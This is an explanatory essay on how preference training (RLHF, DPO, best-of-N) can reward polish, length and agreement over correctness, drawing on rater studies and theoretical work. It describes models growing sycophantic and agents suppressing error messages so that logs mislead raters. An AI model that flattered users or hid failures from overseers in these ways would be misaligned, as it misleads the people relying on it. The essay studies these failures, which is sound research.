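# How preference training favours tone, length and agreement over technical correctness

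## How preference training works, and what a rater can check

Preference optimisation is the stage of a language model's training in which developers adjust the model to give answers that raters prefer. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually a second stage in which it learns to imitate good example answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading models.

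The rater can be a paid contractor, an ordinary user or another language model. Any of them can identify an answer's surface features on a first reading, without checking the content. These features include length, layout, tone, confidence and agreement with the user. Checking correctness, meaning whether the technical content is true or works, takes effort, and for some questions hardly anyone can do it. Training on such ratings may therefore move a model towards better surface features at the expense of correctness.

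In a hypothetical case, a hospital doctor asks a chatbot which drug to give a stable patient who has Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome (an extra electrical pathway between the upper and lower chambers of the heart) and has gone into atrial fibrillation. One answer is 500 words long with neat headings, explains the condition well, and recommends intravenous verapamil with a monitoring plan. The other, three sentences long, warns against verapamil and similar drugs, names procainamide as a usual choice, and adds that a cardiologist should see the heart trace first because the decision may depend on details the question leaves out. The short answer is right, because in this syndrome verapamil can let the extra pathway drive the lower chambers faster, sometimes into a fatal rhythm. The mistake in the long answer is easy to miss because doctors do use verapamil to slow the heart in ordinary atrial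 fibrillation.

If a rater has a few minutes to compare the pair and no medical training, almost everything they can judge unaided favours the long answer.

Until December 2024, workers at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that rates answers from Google's Gemini, could skip prompts far outside their expertise. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives a niche cardiology question as an example. Google then withdrew that option, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Under the new guideline, contractors had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the knowledge for the rest, according to Digitpatrox's *Google’s contractors told to evaluate Gemini responses outside their expertise*.

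Raters also have little time to check responses. One Gemini rater had her timer cut from 30 minutes to 15 per task, with about 500 words to read, fact-check and rate per response, according to a Guardian report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Raters for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had three minutes, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. All of this evidence comes from workers and internal documents at one company's suppliers, and none of it shows how a particular rating affected a particular model.

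### From comparisons to a score

Much later work starts from the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model then produced several answers to each prompt, which differed because a language model samples each answer from a probability distribution over texts. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each pair with a preferred and a rejected answer.

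To turn pairs into scores, developers usually borrow a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose every answer has a hidden positive strength p, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is A's share of the combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can be any number, and divide through by the first term. The result is

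P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of one point gives 0.73, and a gap of three points gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature.

The reward model is the network that supplies r. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a language model by removing its last layer and training it to output one number for a prompt and an answer. For each pair, training minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), a penalty that is large when the model scores the rejected answer well above the preferred one. If the reward model initially gives the long cardiology answer 0.2 and the short one 0.7, it predicts a 38 per cent chance that the rater will pick the long one.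 When the rater does pick it, the penalty is 0.97, and the update raises the long answer's score and lowers the short one's. Once the long answer leads by one point, the penalty has fallen to 0.31. Ouyang and colleagues used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, so the network has to learn properties of text that predict which answer people choose and cannot rely on memorising individual choices.

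### Optimising against the score

Next the developers train the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would drag the policy into strange territory where the reward model has seen no comparisons. So developers subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model, known as the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, the policy π maximises the average of

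r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

over prompts x and its own answers y, where π_ref is the starting model. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as before costs 0.23 reward points. Halve β and the charge halves, so a smaller β means more optimisation pressure. The penalty keeps the policy near the texts on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety. It is blind to the reason for a high score, and it charges the same for a tenfold rise in a correct answer as for a tenfold rise in a padded one.

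Rafailov and colleagues' own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the separate reward model. The best policy under the objective above is exactly π_ref multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging that equation gives the reward of an answer as β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula then contains only the policy and the starting model, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. In the cardiology case, DPO would raise the probability of the long answer relative to the short one without a reward model scoring either. The policy still learns any bias in the comparisons.

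Best-of-N draws N answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, so the policy needs no further training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give its distance from the starting model as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 draws and 5.9 for a thousand. Developers can also train on the selected answers.

AI judges, which are language models prompted to compare or score answers, can replace human raters at the comparison stage. Human comparisons cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, reports that many teams new to the method use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. Nobody outside the laboratories knows what mix of human and AI feedback went into the newest models. An AI judge may well know more cardiology than a contractor does,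 and could pick the right answer here. But unless it has tools or an answer key, it too is working from the text it is given.

### What one score loses

Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into a single number. Information is lost even earlier, when the comparison is recorded. Some interfaces let a rater mark one answer as much better or only slightly better, but developers commonly reduce even that to a winner and a loser. The record doesn't show whether the long cardiology answer won because of its headings, its confident tone, or the rater's belief that verapamil was the right drug.

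Suppose a rater's verdict depends on a weighted sum of correctness, length and tone. Thousands of comparisons can reveal the weights, but only if these properties vary independently across the pairs. If the longer answer is also the more correct one in most pairs, very different weights fit the data about equally well. A reward model can then rely on length and still predict the raters' choices about as well as one that relies on correctness.

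Lambert notes that the preferred answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. Instructions also affect how raters weigh the criteria. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user in the comparisons that trained the reward model, because the criteria conflict when a user asks for something harmful and resolving that conflict was hard. In the final evaluation, they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about.

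### The cost of checking

How much this matters depends on how much time and expertise a rater needs to check an answer. Anyone can confirm in seconds that 17 × 24 is 408, so a confident tone doesn't help a wrong total. Checking a patch to a computer program takes a programmer, a working copy of the software and perhaps an hour. Running the tests helps, but they cover only what somebody thought to test, and a patch with a security hole can pass all of them. Several specialists may need months to check a new proof. Checking a diagnosis may require waiting to see how the illness develops, and even that can mislead, since patients can also recover under the wrong treatment. Frontier questions are among the hardest to check, because few people can judge an answer and no answer key exists.

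The usual defence of preference data is that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Lambert gives this as a core intuition behind the method, and it is hard to dispute for poems or summaries. It is weaker in the cardiology case, where the rater needs to know the fact that determines the right answer. Casper and colleagues class mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable. They observe that pay per example encourages raters to cut corners, and an employer could change how it pays. They class the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental, because people can give poor feedback on such tasks even with full information and plenty of time. Fifteen more minutes would help a programmer judge the patch, but would help the contractor less with the heart patient's case and would barely help someone checking a new proof. Unit tests, answer keys and written rubrics can make checking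 easier where they exist.

Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after purchase. A driver who pays for a new gearbox, for example, seldom learns whether the old one would have lasted. The driver therefore relies on the mechanic's manner and the look of the workshop, which gives sellers reason to invest in both. Licences, reputations and second opinions partly limit this. A contractor who rates chatbot answers is in a worse position than the driver because he never uses the answers he chooses. Even a fault that would show up on first use, such as a patch that crashes the program, stays hidden unless he runs the code. Users who rate answers inside a product sometimes do discover such faults, if they try the answer before rating it.

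### When a surface feature is good evidence

Judging an answer by its tone or length is often sensible. Lambert's lecture on reward models gives two explanations of why the sky is blue. One names Rayleigh scattering and specifies which wavelengths scatter more, while the other mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff". A rater who knew no physics would choose correctly by tone alone, because the second explanation sounds vague for lack of content. Length can also be informative, since a proof with every step written out is longer than one with a gap.

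Length can also be irrelevant to quality. Restating a conclusion three times makes an answer longer but no better. An example in Lambert's lecture on preferences is less clear-cut. The annotator ranks "Paris" below an answer that also mentions the Eiffel Tower and gives a date for when the city became the capital. The extra detail may be welcome, but it also adds a claim that someone should check. Similarly, a model should agree with a user who is right, but agreeing with or flattering a user against the facts or sound judgement is sycophancy.

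The harder answers are to check, the more a rater's accuracy depends on how often the correct answer also looks better. Suppose exactly one answer in each pair is correct, a rater who checks always finds it, and a rater who does not check picks the one that looks better. If the correct answer looks better 60 per cent of the time, a rater who checks nine pairs in ten labels 96 per cent of pairs correctly, and one who checks one in ten labels 64 per cent correctly. If wrong answers tend to be more polished, so that the correct one looks better only 30 per cent of the time, the first rater's accuracy falls to 93 per cent and the second's to 37 per cent, which is worse than choosing at random.

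A correlation between length and preference proves little by itself. A cleaner test is to change a feature such as length while keeping the content fixed, and see whether the preference changes. A feature can also stop indicating quality during training, because a policy rewarded for thorough-looking answers can learn to make answers look thorough when they aren't. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues cite, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

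### Three claims in one

The thesis that preference training favours tone, length and agreement over correctness combines three claims, and each requires its own evidence.

1. Raters lean towards surface features when checking is costly. To test this, researchers need pairs whose correct answer somebody has established independently, and raters who differ in time or expertise.
2. Reward models learn the lean. They might not: careless errors that differ from rater to rater largely cancel over thousands of comparisons. Shared errors do not cancel, and Casper and colleagues warn that raters' mistakes can be correlated. The test is to edit an answer's surface, leave its content alone and see whether the score changes.
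3. Optimisation enlarges the lean, because training applies the same scorer to answer after answer and keeps moving the policy towards whatever scores well. Here researchers have to compare the policy before and after, preferably at several values of β or N. How much true quality a given distance from the starting model can buy is still a matter of research, as in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026).

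Preference training can favour tone, length and agreement and still make a model more accurate, if correctness improves but polish improves faster. Even this modest reading of the thesis matters to readers who take polish as a sign of accuracy. The stronger reading is that training leaves the model wrong more often than before. Establishing that requires measuring correctness directly before and after training, because longer or more agreeable answers are not evidence enough.

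## Theory: how a small lean in the ratings becomes a large change in the model

Simple mathematics shows how much training can amplify a rater's slight preference for polish, and when the extra polish makes answers less correct.

### A toy model

Suppose a policy's answers to a question differ in only two qualities, surface appeal s and correctness c. Each follows a standard normal distribution, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The two are independent, so an appealing answer is as likely to be right as a dull one. The learned reward is

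r = 0.4s + w·c.

The weight of 0.4 on appeal is a mild lean. If two answers are equally correct and one is a standard deviation more appealing, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the more appealing one a 60 per cent chance of being preferred.

How large w is depends on how well raters can check correctness. Suppose a rater's impression of correctness is c plus a random error with variance v. The best estimate of c is the impression divided by 1 + v, so a sensible rater would have w = 1/(1 + v). For a programmer who has run the tests, v might be 0.25, which gives w = 0.8, while for a contractor facing a frontier question, v might be 9, which gives w = 0.1.

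Hiring more contractors would not raise w, because they would all discount what they see in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could also shift raters' preferences in one direction, but they have not measured this.

Now draw 16 answers and keep the one with the highest reward. On average the top of 16 normal draws lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of the reward is √(0.16 + w²), and each quality rises in proportion to its weight:

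- c rises by 1.77 × w / √(0.16 + w²)
- s rises by 1.77 × 0.4 / √(0.16 + w²)

| Checking | w | Correlation of s and c | Change in c | Change in s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (v = 0.25) | 0.8 | 0 | +1.58 | +0.79 |
| Poor (v = 9) | 0.1 | 0 | +0.43 | +1.71 |
| Poor (v = 9) | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.09 | +1.71 |

Raters give appeal the same weight in all three rows. With good checking, the average selected answer is more correct than 94 per cent of the policy's ordinary answers. With poor checking and no correlation, it is more correct than only 67 per cent of them but looks better than 96 per cent, so a 60–40 lean in the ratings has produced a large difference in how the answers look.

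Correctness stalls in the second row but does not fall, and more pressure would not make it fall. Keeping the best of a thousand answers would raise c by 0.79 and s by 3.14. Training with a KL penalty has a similar effect. It raises c by w/β and s by 0.4/β, so halving β doubles both increases.

For correctness to fall, appealing answers must also be wrong more often than dull ones. That could happen where the right answer is short and hedged, as in the cardiology case. With a correlation of −0.3, selecting for appeal lowers correctness, and the direct weight on correctness, w, must offset this. The covariance between c and r is w − 0.12, which is −0.02 when w is 0.1, so c falls by 0.09. If w were 0.8, c would still rise by 1.54 with the same correlation. This calculation holds the weights fixed, but a rater who knew that polished answers were often wrong would give polish less weight, and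 the fall might disappear.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses the term misweighting for a reward that contains the right aims in the wrong proportions, which is the fault in the toy model. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, because selecting on the score selects everything that contributes to it, wanted or not. In a more severe case, the relation between appeal and correctness changes during training. Correctness can then rise and later fall, which cannot happen in the toy model.

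### When agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result that does not need normal distributions. It covers any bounded behaviour g that one can score in an answer, but they concentrate on endorsing a user's false belief. Since the best policy under the KL penalty is the starting model reweighted by exp(r/β),

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z,

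where the covariance is over the starting model's own answers and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over those answers. (Their paper writes β for the inverse of this β.) A behaviour becomes more common if it tends to occur in the answers with the larger values of exp(r/β).

Suppose the starting model endorses a user's mistake 20 per cent of the time, every endorsing answer scores half a point more than every correcting one, and β is 0.5. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of endorsement by e, about 2.7, so the model endorses the mistake 40 per cent of the time.

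For a yes-or-no behaviour with starting frequency p, the change is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among answers that show the behaviour and m₀ the average among those that do not. Under weak pressure (a large β) this comes close to p(1 − p)/β times the gap in mean reward between the two groups. One can then predict the direction of drift by asking whether agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

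Under strong pressure (a small β), the type of answer with the higher average score can become less common, because exp(r/β) gives most weight to the highest scores. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while nine in ten correcting answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.3. If the starting model agrees half the time, a β of 2 raises agreement to 55 per cent, but a β of 0.5 cuts it to 15 per cent because the rare excellent corrections receive most of the weight. A few flattering answers with very high scores could have the opposite effect.

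Best-of-N follows a similar rule. Keeping the highest-scoring of N answers multiplies an answer's probability by N·U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. With 16 draws, the top answer becomes 16 times as likely and a median answer about 1/2,000 as likely.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), a starting model that is sure of its answer, whatever the user believes, barely changes. Shapira and colleagues conclude that such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification, but this holds only for moderate pressure. In the half-point example, if a model starts out endorsing the mistake 1 per cent of the time, the frequency rises only to 2.7 per cent when β is 0.5. When β is 0.1, the odds grow 148-fold and the frequency reaches 60 per cent. The risk is greater on frontier questions in either case, because a model is less likely to start out sure of the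 answer.

### How ratings create the gap

Under preference training, the reward gap comes from the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues point out that only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, can separate the scores of agreeing and correcting answers. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average over these pairs of the log-odds, log[P/(1 − P)], where P is the probability that a rater chooses the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly and the data are unlimited, this statistic equals the gap in mean reward.

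Real raters will not fit the model exactly, so the statistic guarantees a gap only when it exceeds a margin. If every probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and the reward model is off by an average of two percentage points on mixed pairs, the margin is 0.22. The statistic would reach that margin if raters chose the agreeing answer a little over 55 per cent of the time.

A policy can drift towards correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth is so gushing that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 per cent of comparisons with a correction. But the log-odds of winning are +0.41 for each tactful answer and −4.60 for the gushing one, which average to −0.09 across the ten, so under weak pressure the policy drifts slightly towards correction.

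This exception is narrow, because under stronger pressure the policy drops the gushing answers but keeps the tactful ones, which still outscore the corrections. If the policy began by agreeing half the time, it would agree 98 per cent of the time with a β of 0.1.

Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Because of the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training makes a model more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. A politically balanced set of prompts would not remove the bias. If raters reward answers that endorse whatever the user believes, people on both sides of an issue contribute comparisons that favour agreement.

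### A test on public reward models

To see how often the gap occurs, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test and pressured the model in two ways. In one, the user suggests a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. In the other, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, telling the model to support the user's stance in 64 and to put accuracy first in the rest. They then scored all the answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

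Answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that corrected the user on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers next applied best-of-N to answers from a separate model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence for the mechanism because they had already sorted the prompts, using a different model's answers.

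It is weaker evidence about agreement. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, and the researchers did not control for length or emotional intensity, so some of the gap may reflect an encouraging style rather than agreement. Not every prompt contains a false belief, either. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Deployed systems also often use much larger, private reward models, which may behave differently.

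Average sycophancy can rise even if the reward favours correction on most prompts. Suppose a model endorses the user's mistake 10 per cent of the time on every prompt, the reward favours either agreement or correction by half a point, and β is 0.25. On the 35 per cent of prompts where the reward favours agreement, the rate rises to 45 per cent. On the other 65 per cent, it falls to 1.5 per cent. The overall average rises to about 17 per cent because a rate that starts at 10 per cent can rise much further than it can fall.

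Shapira and colleagues found more sycophancy in a publicly released model trained with reinforcement learning than in the model it started from. That is one pair of models, and the comparison cannot show whether this asymmetry caused the increase.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief, where

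λ = β log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if that is negative. In the example where endorsement rose from 20 to 40 per cent, the penalty is half a point, and it brings the rate back to 20. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the penalised one has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would have produced. It therefore gives up as little as possible of what training taught, at least by that measure. It does not remove sycophancy that was already in the starting model.

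A separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation at scale, so the researchers also derive a single penalty that holds the average steady. They do not train a model with either version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward.

The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement. An answer can support the user's view by leaving things out, and a detector may mistake neutrality for mild endorsement. Training against a faulty detector also rewards the policy for producing answers that the detector misclassifies. The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so someone has to know whether the user is wrong, which on a frontier question may be as hard as judging the answer. Penalising one surface feature can also push the policy towards another, an effect known as reward bias substitution.

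### Paying for what one can measure

Another response to a flawed score is to optimise less hard against it. Economists reached a similar conclusion about employees' pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a worker whose job has several parts, some much easier to measure than others. They discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the skills on the test. They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils test answers to improve her performance rating.

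In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, pay is a linear function of the measurements and the worker dislikes risk. In the main case, how much the worker dislikes the work depends only on total effort. An hour on one task is then as unpleasant as an hour on another, so a bonus for one task draws effort away from the rest. They prove that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer has a good, objective measure of some of the output. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for the tasks that compete with it.

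A language model doesn't tire or worry about risk, so the result doesn't apply directly. Instead of limited hours, it has a limited distance it can move from the starting model. In the toy model without correlation, the squares of the changes in c and s always add up to 1.77², so any movement towards appeal leaves less room for movement towards correctness. By this analogy, developers should use a larger β where correctness is hard to check, even if raters judge tone and layout very accurately.

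Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A developer could similarly train hard on problems with a verifiable reward and more gently on questions where the reward depends on raters' impressions.

### Leaving something out of the reward

Raters in the toy model can see correctness, though poorly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a case where a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a machine optimises a proxy reward that leaves some of them out entirely. All the attributes draw on a common resource, so beyond some point the machine can raise one only by lowering another.

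Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, while the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so they optimise those two.

Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Optimisation first evens out the values, and the total peaks at 20 when all four are at 5. If the system continues until revenue and engagement are 7.07 each and the other two are zero, the total drops to 14.1, even though the proxy score has risen throughout. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's run, true value also rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

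They prove two general results. The first is that if optimisation settles at a fixed point, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. The second applies when any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level.

The second result depends on the trade-off as well as the omission. In the toy model with independent qualities, a reward that ignored correctness completely would leave c unchanged. An answer has a comparable trade-off if a word limit means that reassurance displaces a necessary warning, or if the policy works on presentation instead of checking a calculation. But adding a heading does not make a proof less accurate. The theorem also assumes that optimisation continues indefinitely, whereas developers use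 a KL penalty and stop training.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either holding the omitted attributes constant or repeatedly revising the proxy. They show that revision can guarantee improvement if the machine wastes no resources, changes the world slowly between revisions, and always receives a proxy made up of the attributes that currently matter most. Collecting fresh comparisons during training is similar, but it works only if raters notice which quality has declined, and they may not notice a decline in correctness on frontier questions.

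Even a small error in a reward can have serious effects when a system acts over many steps. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to a final goal worth far more, but moving on commits it to a very long period in another state. If the reward gives even a little credit for the intermediate goal, the agent earns the highest average reward by staying there permanently. The example depends on the agent being able to collect the same small reward repeatedly, so it applies better to a long task with tools than to a single answer.

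### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who cannot see everything an AI system did. A rater compares records of the work, forms a belief about what happened in each case, and tends to choose the record that suggests the better outcome. With unlimited comparisons of this kind, ordinary RLHF learns how good the work looks to the rater and trains the policy to maximise that.

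In one of their examples, an agent has to install two pieces of software and can suppress error messages, while the rater sees only a log. When the log contains nothing about the second installation, the rater cannot tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, the agent earns the most reward by suppressing errors, but a sufficiently suspicious rater removes that incentive.

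A rater who is too suspicious can also reward the wrong behaviour. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, but the agent can choose to print a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read. If the rater assumes that silence means the agent did nothing, the long log gets a higher rating than a quiet success. The extra text shows that the work was done, which is one explanation of why training might lengthen answers even though raters dislike length in itself.

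Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing the trained policy with the truly best one. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the trained policy's performance by more on average, which makes it look better than the best policy. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the trained policy's performance by less on average, but its true performance is worse. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the rater and does not require the model to intend it.

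The paper proves that the trained policy must have at least one of these faults if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and if no policy both is best and looks best to the rater. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. The problem extends to DPO.

A developer who knew exactly how raters form their beliefs could account for those beliefs during training. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of the software examples. The adjusted method found the best policy in three of them, while ordinary RLHF found it in none.

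Some ambiguity can remain even with that knowledge and unlimited data. In the first software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the comparisons reveal only an average value for the two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. The same problem arises when every rater finds a sound proof and a flawed one equally convincing. More comparisons from the same raters cannot separate the two proofs, though a better way of checking them might.

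### Quantities that only data can supply

Theory cannot determine the size or even the sign of the tilt in real preference data. In the toy model with a correlation of −0.3, correctness falls by 0.09 if w is 0.1 but rises by 0.14 if w is 0.15. Nobody can work out from first principles which value of w better describes a contractor judging a cardiology answer. The correlation is just as uncertain and may differ across subjects and models.

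## Preference data: what ordinary raters reward

People who compare chatbot answers choose the longer, more confident or more agreeable one somewhat more often than chance. They aren't necessarily making a mistake. If the longer answer is the correct one in 60 per cent of pairs, raters who always choose the correct answer will choose the longer one 60 per cent of the time without considering length.

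Studies of ordinary raters (non-specialists in the question) seldom keep the content of answers fixed or fully control for correctness, so they only partly separate bias from good judgement. The best-known studies date from 2023 and early 2024. The models they used are long out of date, but their findings about human readers may be less dated.

### Length

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowd-workers to score answers to prompts for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. Scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. A longer guide may leave out fewer steps, so this pattern doesn't show whether raters rewarded padding or substance.

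Programming questions allow a better test, because researchers can check whether an answer works. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The researchers compared its replies with the accepted human answers, official documentation and tutorials. They found errors in 52 per cent of the replies and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material in 77 per cent. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 214 for the human ones.

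The error rate reflects a strict standard, under which one wrong term made the whole answer incorrect. *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* (2023) reports a lower rate, with factual errors in 27 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 2 per cent of human ones. Kabir and colleagues found factual errors in 36 per cent of the incorrect answers, or about 19 per cent of all answers. Conceptual errors, such as misreading the question, were more common.

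The researchers then showed 12 people with programming experience, most of them students, pairs of answers from ChatGPT and Stack Overflow. Both answers had the same formatting and appeared in random order. Participants could search the web and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes and got through five questions on average, or about four minutes per pair of answers. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions in the set. Participants preferred its answer 35 per cent of the time and overlooked its errors 39 per cent of the time.

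Participants preferred the human answer in about two comparisons out of three. In interviews about why they had preferred wrong answers, they mentioned comprehensiveness and articulate language. The evidence that people missed errors is fairly direct, because the researchers had identified the errors beforehand. The explanation for the preferences is weaker, because it depends on what a dozen people said about their own choices, and the answers differed in length, tone and content at the same time.

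In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), the researchers judged the answers themselves and preferred ChatGPT's on 97 of 130 Stack Overflow questions. They cited clarity, readability, and better coverage of edge cases and alternative solutions. Covering an edge case takes extra words, which a programmer may find useful. Yet the judges in *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* rated human answers higher on clarity and readability as well as correctness. None of these studies shortened an answer while keeping its content, so they can't show how much length alone affects ratings.

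### Confidence

Hosking and colleagues went further with tone. A hidden instruction told the models either to sound cautious, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or to sound authoritative and persuasive, as if they knew it well. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Crowd-workers then marked factual errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers marked as factually wrong were:

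| Style of answer | According to crowd-workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Of the five styles, crowd-workers found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones. The researchers, however, found about twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Answers in complex language had fewer errors than those in simple language, which suggests that raters would have been somewhat justified in taking complex language as a good sign.

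Raters earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers for errors. Median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, so they probably spent less than three minutes on each pair.

The instructions in this experiment changed what the models claimed as well as how they claimed it. The comparison therefore relies on the researchers' own checks, which covered only about 60 answers in each style. With so few answers, the difference between assertive answers and those with no style instruction could easily be due to chance. The difference between cautious and assertive answers is less likely to be due to chance.

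In a quality check for the same project, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd-workers an answer to a different prompt. Crowd-workers marked these answers as factually wrong more often, although the mismatch made them irrelevant but no less true. This suggests that a general impression can distort a judgement about facts. Factual errors also lowered overall scores much less than refusals did. That analysis counted only errors that other crowd-workers had spotted, so errors that nobody noticed presumably mattered even less.

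Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain", in public comparison data. Weakeners appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of preferred ones. Strengtheners appeared in 2.95 per cent of rejected texts and 2.72 per cent of preferred ones. Raters therefore slightly favoured plain statements over expressions of doubt or certainty.

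These differences are small, and Zhou and colleagues did not control for correctness. In their tests of nine models on multiple-choice questions, answers with strengtheners were right 53 per cent of the time and answers with weakeners 32 per cent. If the comparison data were similar, raters who disliked hedged answers would often have been rejecting wrong ones.

Another of their experiments tested the effect of wording alone. Twenty-five participants saw difficult questions about national capitals, with only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's", and not the answer itself. They had to choose between relying on the reply and looking the answer up. They relied on confident openings nearly 90 per cent of the time and on hedged ones about 10 per cent. They relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is", about as often as on confident ones. The long cardiology answer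 could therefore have seemed certain just by leaving out any doubt.

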